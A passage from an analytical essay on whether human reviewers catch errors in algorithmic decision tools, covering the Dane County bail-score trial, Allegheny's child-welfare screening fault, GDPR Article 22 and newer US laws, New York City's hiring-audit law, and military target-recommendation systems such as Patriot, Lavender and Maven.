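The judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations when the judge had not seen them, and in this trial seeing the score raised agreement by less than six percentage points. A high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a judge is deferring to a score. In most of the disagreements the judge was more lenient than the recommendation, unlike in the overrides that Green describes. Even with the printout, the judge rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond.

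To find out whether the score improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two errors a judge can make. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime or misses court. The other is demanding cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can directly observe only the first error. But because chance decided in which cases the judge saw the score, the cases with and without it should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble. If showing the score leads the judge to give more of those people signature bonds, it must reduce needless bail by the same amount.

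Let *m* be the share of all cases that end in a signature bond followed by trouble, and *g* the share that end in a signature bond with no trouble. The effect of showing the score on the judge's total error rate is then

(*m* shown − *m* withheld) − (*g* shown − *g* withheld).

Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes can serve as an example. With the score withheld, 211 of the 943 people received signature bonds and committed a new crime, while 494 received them and did not. With the score shown, the figures were 202 and 503 of 948. In percentage points, the effect is

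(21.31 − 22.38) − (53.06 − 52.39) = −1.74.

The judge apparently made slightly fewer errors with the score, but chance can easily produce a difference of several points in groups of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates in their fuller analysis. They also looked separately at cases with each recommendation and found no sign that the score helped the judge override it correctly.

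Following the score automatically would not have been better. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more needless bail. For violent crime, their overall error rate was also significantly higher. The language model Llama 3, given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

Whether the judge or the score does better depends on how bad needless bail is relative to a missed risk. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if one case of needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, and the data do not favour the score at any value tested. Bainbridge's objection that an operator cannot check a superior machine has little force here, because the score was not clearly superior to the judge.

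*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from the full trial. Decisions shifted modestly toward the recommendations when judges saw the scores. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds if the judge saw the score, compared with 58% if not. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without them, a difference that chance can explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

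These results are weaker evidence about judges than they first appear. Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guess. They suggest that the score distinguished poorly between high and low risk in Dane County, since people with very different scores missed court at similar rates, and they estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If both are right, even a judge who used the score perfectly could have done little to reduce crime or missed court dates.

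The county stopped randomizing before the trial's results were available. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The first interim report appeared that August and warned that it was too early for conclusions, and the final results came four years after the change. Still, few jurisdictions have run such a trial. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), which looks at the wider literature, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

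### Allegheny County: officials who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch a program's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records on the family to estimate each child's risk of being removed from home by the authorities and the risk that someone will report the family again. The worker sees only the highest score for any child in the family, from 1 to 20. If a child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

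The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared both sets with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because the workers had no choice in those.

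The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But the workers did not rely only on the scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the rest. Families who should have been labeled mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. What happened after the visits gives some support to these choices. Among the investigated families in the 11 to 15 band, social workers provided services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

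The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones, which means they could tell the two apart, but not very well. Some of their rejections of correct labels may have been reasonable, because the score measures only one consideration and the county cannot investigate every family.

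De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions, so they offer several explanations without testing each one. The workers had heard the call, and they had the time and access to check the administrative records, where the correct information remained available even when the tool had read a zero. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, and it is unclear whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. They had the authority to depart from the score, although closing a case with the mandatory label took extra effort.

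The tool displayed a number without the data behind it, which may also have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it possible that a list of the family's history would have helped workers spot the false zeros sooner, but also that workers would have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

The kind of error the workers faced also matters. The fault concerned past events, so a worker with access to the records could discover that the tool had missed an earlier removal from home. The study treats the correctly calculated score as right, so it does not measure whether workers catch the tool's ordinary errors, in which accurate records lead to a wrong prediction. The judge in Dane County also had extra information and full authority to disagree, but the errors there were of this second type, and the judge could not check a prediction of future behaviour against any record. De-Arteaga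 and colleagues note that people are less reliable at judging forecasts than at recognising a mislabelled picture.

They also describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced incorrect recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences. Like the Allegheny workers, the judges caught errors in one direction better than in the other, so the overall share of errors caught can hide a serious weakness in one direction.

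### Algorithm registers and rules on human review

Several Dutch cities now publish lists of the programs they use, called algorithm registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies the register of one unnamed city. It lists 18 programs in use, including Avola, which helps caseworkers determine whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that developers have written from the law, so it does not predict anyone's behaviour. According to the register, Avola only supports the decision, and the caseworker has the final say.

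A legal adviser from a civil-society organisation told the researchers that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or have to justify any departure from Avola in writing to quality-assurance staff. An ombudsman's researcher said the personal data Avola checks could be out of date. In that case, a caseworker who sees the program as a neutral application of the law might approve a wrongful refusal. The Allegheny workers often caught this type of factual error, but they had the correct records and time to read them.

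It is unknown whether Dutch caseworkers catch such errors, because the study relied on documents and eight participants and did not observe caseworkers at work. The city does not appear to know either. According to its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, nobody tracked error metrics. Asked about these metrics, staff wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a count of errors, the city cannot calculate the share that its caseworkers correct. The public register confirms that the assessment took place but omits the staff's answer.

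American states are adopting similar safeguards. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules for government AI that include program inventories, impact assessments and required human review. Spatola welcomes this as progress but warns that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgment just because one is present.

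Spatola, a social psychologist, bases the warning partly on his own experiments. People who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. If officials respond the same way, testing how well they catch errors in the week an agency introduces a program would overestimate how well they catch them a year later.

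## Automated-decision laws that do not apply when a person takes part

Many policies in Green's survey restrict only decisions that a program makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known example. An organisation can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision, even if that person misses most of the program's mistakes.

### One loan refusal in three versions

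Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes the right. An organisation may make one only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

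Suppose a bank's program confuses a loan applicant with someone of the same name who once defaulted, and rates her as a bad risk. The bank could refuse the loan in any of these ways:

- **Automatic refusal.** The program sends the letter, and no employee sees the application.
- **Click-through.** An employee confirms 200 refusals a day without opening the files.
- **Reassessment.** An employee with the power to grant the loan reads the application and the credit record, does not notice the confusion, and refuses.

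The table shows her protections, assuming that in the automatic and click-through versions the bank relies on the contract or on her consent.

| | Automatic refusal | Click-through | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 applies | yes | yes, on the authorities' reading | no |
| Right to have a person step in, to give her view and to contest the refusal | yes | yes | no |
| Right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
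| Right to see and correct her data | yes | yes | yes |

The GDPR's general rules, shown in the last row, apply however the bank decides. *Humanwashing*, a short position paper by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), goes too far when it treats human involvement as if it removed all GDPR protection. The bank must still have a legal basis for using the applicant's data and keep the data accurate. But to use her right of correction, she has to suspect that the data are wrong, and in the reassessment version the bank need not explain how the program reached its rating.

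The mistake and the harm are the same in all three versions, but she loses the right to contest the refusal in the version where an employee studied her case, even though the employee missed the error.

### Meaningful involvement

If "solely" is read literally, Article 22 would not cover the click-through either. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines in 2018, which require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Wilson and colleagues note that the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also insists that "human input needs to be meaningful". They add that suppliers and organisations rarely make clear how they achieve this.

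The guidelines deal with the crudest form of evasion, but they are hard to enforce. The applicant cannot see whether anyone opened her file, and the bank is the first to judge whether its own procedure is meaningful. A regulator that investigates can check employees' authority, training and time per case. Employees need all three to catch errors, but Green found that people who have them still do not reliably catch errors.

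### Scores on which others draw strongly

A different problem arises when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its business partners made the decisions. Such a lender generally cannot explain the score either, because it lacks the same information.

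The CJEU decided that calculating the score can itself be a decision under Article 22. The score came from automated processing, and it affected OQ significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. An insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final act counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

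The agency therefore needs one of the three permitted grounds. If it relies on a national law, that law must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, and a right to human intervention. These are requirements for the machine, and in other cases the "solely" condition can prevent them from applying. In the loan example, the agency falls under Article 22 if the bank that buys its score refuses nearly everyone who scores low, even if a bank employee reads every file.

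This test is better than a formal one because it depends on what lenders do with the score. However, Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the CJEU relied on the referring German court's description of what lenders do rather than establishing it itself. If that description were disputed, frequent agreement between bank staff and the score would be weak evidence that staff follow it, as the Dane County trial showed for judges.

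The judgment also sets no figure for "almost all". A bank that refuses 99% of low-scoring applicants presumably meets the standard, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 80% does. A bank could reach 80% by having employees study the files and correct errors, or by approving one in five low-scoring applicants at random. Both would weaken the link between score and refusal, but only the employees' corrections would help people whom the program had misjudged.

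The ruling concerned an agency, a lender and an applicant, and the CJEU tied its warning about circumvention to that arrangement. It is less clear how far the reasoning applies when a bank calculates its own score and gives it to its staff.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article would list the cases in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticises the proposal as a move away from a general ban.

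The proposal would at least have weakened one incentive for a bank to add a token employee. If Article 22 permits the automatic refusal anyway, the bank gains less by avoiding the article, though it would still avoid the applicant's right to contest the decision.

The member states appear to have dropped the change. In February, the Council, where their governments negotiate, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the draft compromise seemed to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. By June, a compromise was on its way to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). As of October 2026, no amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law.

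### Newer thresholds

Lawmakers elsewhere have tried other wordings. The table gives the phrase on which each law turns.

| Law | Operative words | Can human involvement take a decision outside it? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | yes, if meaningful | in force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | yes | these provisions in force since February 2026 |
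| California's privacy regulations | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | yes, on three conditions | duties begin 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | "a non-de minimis factor" that "affects the outcome" | only if the output has no material influence | due to begin 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | yes, depending on the weight of the output | in effect since July 2023 |
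| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | sometimes, but never if the system profiles people | duties on high-risk systems not yet in effect |

The British act explicitly refers to "meaningful" human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. The act permits most fully automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result, but sets tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation therefore gains less by claiming that a person was involved than it would under the GDPR, though it still avoids the safeguards by doing so.

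California's rules on automated decisions are more detailed. They exempt a business if a person knows how to interpret the program's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered programs whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the state's privacy agency removed that part before adopting the rules in 2025. The final conditions resemble the requirements for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, but a loan officer could meet all three and still fail to notice that the program had confused the applicant with someone of the same name.

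The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* departs furthest from the "solely" model. It applies if a program's output has more than a minimal role in a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or a home, and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law still applies if an employee makes the final decision. In all three versions of the loan refusal, the applicant would receive a plain description of the program's role within 30 days. She could also ask how to correct her data and request a human review, which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

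The bill's definition of that review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the available primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". The last condition concerns what the reviewer does, while most other laws describe only the reviewer's position. But the definition includes no way to measure whether a reviewer defaults to the output, and a reviewer who never does so can still be wrong.

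An organisation can also argue that the output did not affect the outcome because the employee would have refused the loan anyway. This argument is difficult to disprove in a single case, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court used similar reasoning to uphold the sentence in *Loomis*. The bill also excludes tools that merely summarise or organise information for human review. A summary without a score can still mislead an employee by leaving out a fact that would have changed the decision.

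Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on 14 May and that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The bill replaced a 2024 law that had not yet taken effect. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, lists the requirements Colorado dropped, including a duty of care, risk management programs and annual impact assessments. The new law therefore has a threshold that is hard to escape but imposes relatively light duties.

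The EU AI Act normally treats AI systems as high-risk when they are used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns but does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or performs a preparatory task. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system.

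The exemption for a "preparatory task" does not apply in the cases discussed here, because the act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. The bank's credit program would therefore remain subject to the high-risk rules, including the requirements for human oversight, in all three versions. Without the rule on profiling, the exemption could have been as broad as the one created by the word "solely", since almost any score can pass for preparation when a person signs the decision.

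### How employers used New York City's threshold

New York City's law has been in effect long enough for researchers to examine how organisations respond. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law does not prohibit tools that produce large differences.

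City rules limit "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment. Two employers using the same tool can therefore have different duties.

An employer can also easily lower a tool's weight without reducing its influence. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a total in which the tool's score counts for 40%, an interview for 41% and a writing test for 19%, all marked out of 10. The interview has the largest weight, so the second situation does not apply. But if interviewers give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8, while the tool's scores range from 1 to 10, the interview usually changes the gap between two candidates' totals by at most 0.41 points, while the tool can change it by up to 3.6. The tool then largely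 determines the ranking.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a discretion that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered". *Null Compliance* (2024) studied how employers used this discretion by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit report.

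A missing report does not prove a violation. The employer may use no such tool, may have sent its notice by email, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and the researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Those 23 replies do not show how many employers avoided the law by involving a person in decisions, since some may have had no tool at all. There is more direct evidence on the websites, where some employers told job seekers that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That is not enough to exempt an employer from this law. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so practice may differ in other kinds of work.

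Employers also had a reason to stay outside the law's scope, because a published audit that shows a large difference between groups can help someone bring a discrimination case. Under a common American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate attracts suspicion if it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would not meet that threshold, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The published results therefore probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

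The city did little to check employers' claims. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It accepted most of the audit's recommendations, including one to interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

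Better enforcement would still leave recruiters' decisions unexamined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit must test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool tested alone could pass even if recruiters overrode its recommendations more often for one group than for another, as judges in Kentucky did with a risk score.

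### Is there a good case for the threshold?

Lawmakers have reasons to limit these laws to decisions in which the machine dominates. Almost every office uses software that contributes something to decisions about people, and a law that covered all of it would impose notices and audits on trivial uses. A broad law can also be hard to sustain politically. Colorado replaced its 2024 law, and CBS News (2026) quotes the sponsor of both versions as calling the original "pretty aggressive". Lawmakers may also want to respect professional judgment, since a loan officer who considers a score among other evidence is making their own decision, and existing law already holds the lender responsible for it.

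Respect for professional judgment is a good reason to allow assisted decisions but a weaker reason to withhold information from applicants, because officers can still decide as they think best when applicants receive a notice and have a right to contest the decision. The proportionality argument is strongest for minor decisions, but several of these laws already exclude them. Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and Colorado's bill covers only consequential decisions.

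The cost argument depends on how much protection people lose when the law stops applying, which depends on the operator's catch rate, *d*. Suppose a bank's program wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. Suppose also that, when the refusals are automatic and Article 22 applies, 30% of these 50 people contest the refusal and 80% of those succeed. The bank then corrects 12 refusals, leaving 38 people wrongly refused.

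If an employee reviews every refusal and the applicants lose the right to contest, 50 × (1 − *d*) people remain wrongly refused, where *d* is the share of errors the employee catches. That leaves 30 people if the employee catches 40% of the errors and 45 if the employee catches 10%. The employee protects applicants better than Article 22 does only if *d* is above 24%.

These figures are invented, and more realistic ones might favour the threshold. If only 5% of wrongly refused people contest, because few suspect an error or have time to complain, contests under Article 22 would correct just two refusals. A poor reviewer who looks at every case could correct more. When someone does contest, another employee reviews the decision and may again follow the program, although that employee also receives new evidence from the applicant.

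But a law could require the bank to let people contest refusals whether or not an employee has reviewed them. If those whom the employee misses contest as often and as successfully as in the first example, removing the right costs

12 × (1 − *d*)

additional wrong refusals per 1,000 applicants. At a catch rate of 90% this is about one person, and a legislature could reasonably decide that the right is not worth the expense. At 10% it is almost eleven. A legislature that does not know *d* cannot tell which of these it has chosen.

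If even twelve additional errors per 1,000 would do little harm, the exemption is reasonable for any value of *d*, and no measurement is needed. For loans, jobs and housing, justifying the exemption requires evidence about the people who review the decisions. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027 and could use them to require such evidence. For example, the rules could require lenders to include files with known errors among those their reviewers see and record how many the reviewers correct.

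## Target recommendations in military operations

Military rules have an exemption much like the one in Article 22. Special policies cover weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and diplomats have discussed such weapons for more than a decade. Software that recommends targets to an officer mostly falls outside these policies and discussions because the officer decides, although both kinds of system can lead to the wrong people being killed.

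Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A recommendation system analyses images, signals and other intelligence and proposes a building, vehicle or person as a target, but has no weapon of its own. People then decide whether to attack and with what.

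### Rules for weapons and rules for recommendations

The main US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval, and neither do some defensive systems that an operator supervises.

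The Department of Defense directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If a missile system ranks targets for its own operator, the directive covers it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A separate program that draws up target lists for a headquarters is harder to fit into the definition, since any aircraft or gun might carry out the attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

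The directive's phrase about human judgment is also vague. Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it has lacked a clear definition. The directive gives no number for deciding whether an officer who approves 50 targets an hour is exercising an appropriate level of judgment. CNAS (2023), another think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations and that the 2023 revision left it unchanged.

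In June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive was central to a debate in Washington over whether the government had adequate safeguards for AI-assisted bombing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had just ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public as of late November, so it is unclear whether the update will extend the directive to recommendation software.

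Weaker guidance covers military AI more broadly. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system in use, the Pentagon will not know how many of the system's errors operators catch.

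The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate, also concern weapons that act by themselves. On 21 November 2026, after a five-day review conference in Geneva, the convention's member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend that the instrument become a binding treaty, but that the states did not agree to negotiate one. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, since 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

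The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. But even this ban would not by itself stop an army from using software to list people as targets, as long as someone approves each name.

The laws of war apply in both cases. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. A commander cannot escape these duties by blaming a program, because they fall on people.

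But what is feasible depends on the circumstances, and lawyers judge a commander by the information available at the time. A commander who attacked the wrong house after reasonably trusting a program that was usually right may have broken no rule. Whether the trust was reasonable depends on how often the program errs and how often its reviewers notice, and the protocol does not require anyone to measure either.

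### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot is a weapon rather than a program that lists targets, but its operators had to decide whether a computer had identified a target correctly, a task that is now common elsewhere.

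The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, and got no answer, probably because the transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had limited information about other aircraft in the area. The track met the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired under their rules for self-defence.

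The board of inquiry criticised the classification criteria and the operators' training as well as the crew's decision. The criteria were too broad because they were based on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. Training had taught operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

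The crew could have caught the error, but they had little evidence that did not come from the computer. The transponder was their main independent check, and the lack of a reply from it appeared to confirm the error. Bainbridge's objection to asking people to approve a computer's decisions applies especially strongly to a crew that has one minute to decide and believes a missile is coming.

The crew in the second shootdown lost track of what the machine would do next, rather than approving a wrong classification as the first crew had. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computer displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and the crew received an order to make the launchers ready. They did not intend to fire yet, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched at once.

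The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a report of January 2005. It described an operating protocol that was largely automatic and operators who were trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so

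4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

of its missile warnings would concern friendly aircraft. An operator who trusts every warning from this very accurate classifier would be wrong almost a third of the time.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, and the changes to software, displays and training that this would require. The software and display changes matter as much as the involvement, because a more sceptical crew with the same information would also hesitate over real missiles, and people the battery protects could die as a result.

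In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, similarly criticised the Army's reliance on routine drills, which do not prepare crews to judge unusual situations. The Army had trained operators to trust automation, yet after the shootdowns a senior officer complained of their lack of vigilance and their uncritical trust in it.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

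Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave civilians a simpler version of the Patriot crews' task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Horowitz was director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, the year the directive was last revised, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The study's sample was 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After answering once, some saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser was well tested, and others that it was still under development.

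People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among those who knew AI best. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their own competence. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described also affected reliance on the AI.

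If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could do harm by making wary novices overconfident. The experiment cannot establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's experience rather than assigning it at random. People who seek out AI may differ in other ways from those who avoid it. The participants were also members of the public, who were not under attack or under pressure from a superior officer to answer. Soldiers may also trust a machine too little, as the cadets in the West Point study did.

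### Gaza, Iraq, Syria and Iran

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, in an account published in April 2024, that the army used a program called Lavender to recommend targets in its war in Gaza. They said it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army allowed wide use of the program after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding it right in about 90% of cases.

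The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what the verification involved.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly have worked. Checking for a man's name or voice can reveal that the program marked a woman by mistake, but not that it marked a male civilian. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and nearly all the men among them would pass the check. The account does not establish how many of these people the army approved as targets or attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths. The sample of several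 hundred names measured only the program's errors. To learn what the officers' review added, the army would have needed a separate sample, drawn from names the officers had approved.

American officials have spoken more openly about using such software, though not about how well people check it. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that people checked the results at every step, and that a separate program that suggested attack plans and weapons had frequently fallen short of human planners in an exercise. This is some evidence that officers can recognise poor suggestions, at least in an exercise and when the suggestions are worse than their own ideas.

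The newest documented uses come from the war with Iran. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools. He said that people would always make the final decision on what to strike, and that the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Citing unnamed sources, *The Washington Post* reported the same month that the Pentagon's Maven system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets.

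The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which, according to Liang, had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Even this unusually public argument about limits on military AI thus concerned weapons that act alone and did not cover how carefully an officer should check a recommendation.

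| | Israel in Gaza | United States in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| The military states | analysts verify each target independently | people make every final decision |
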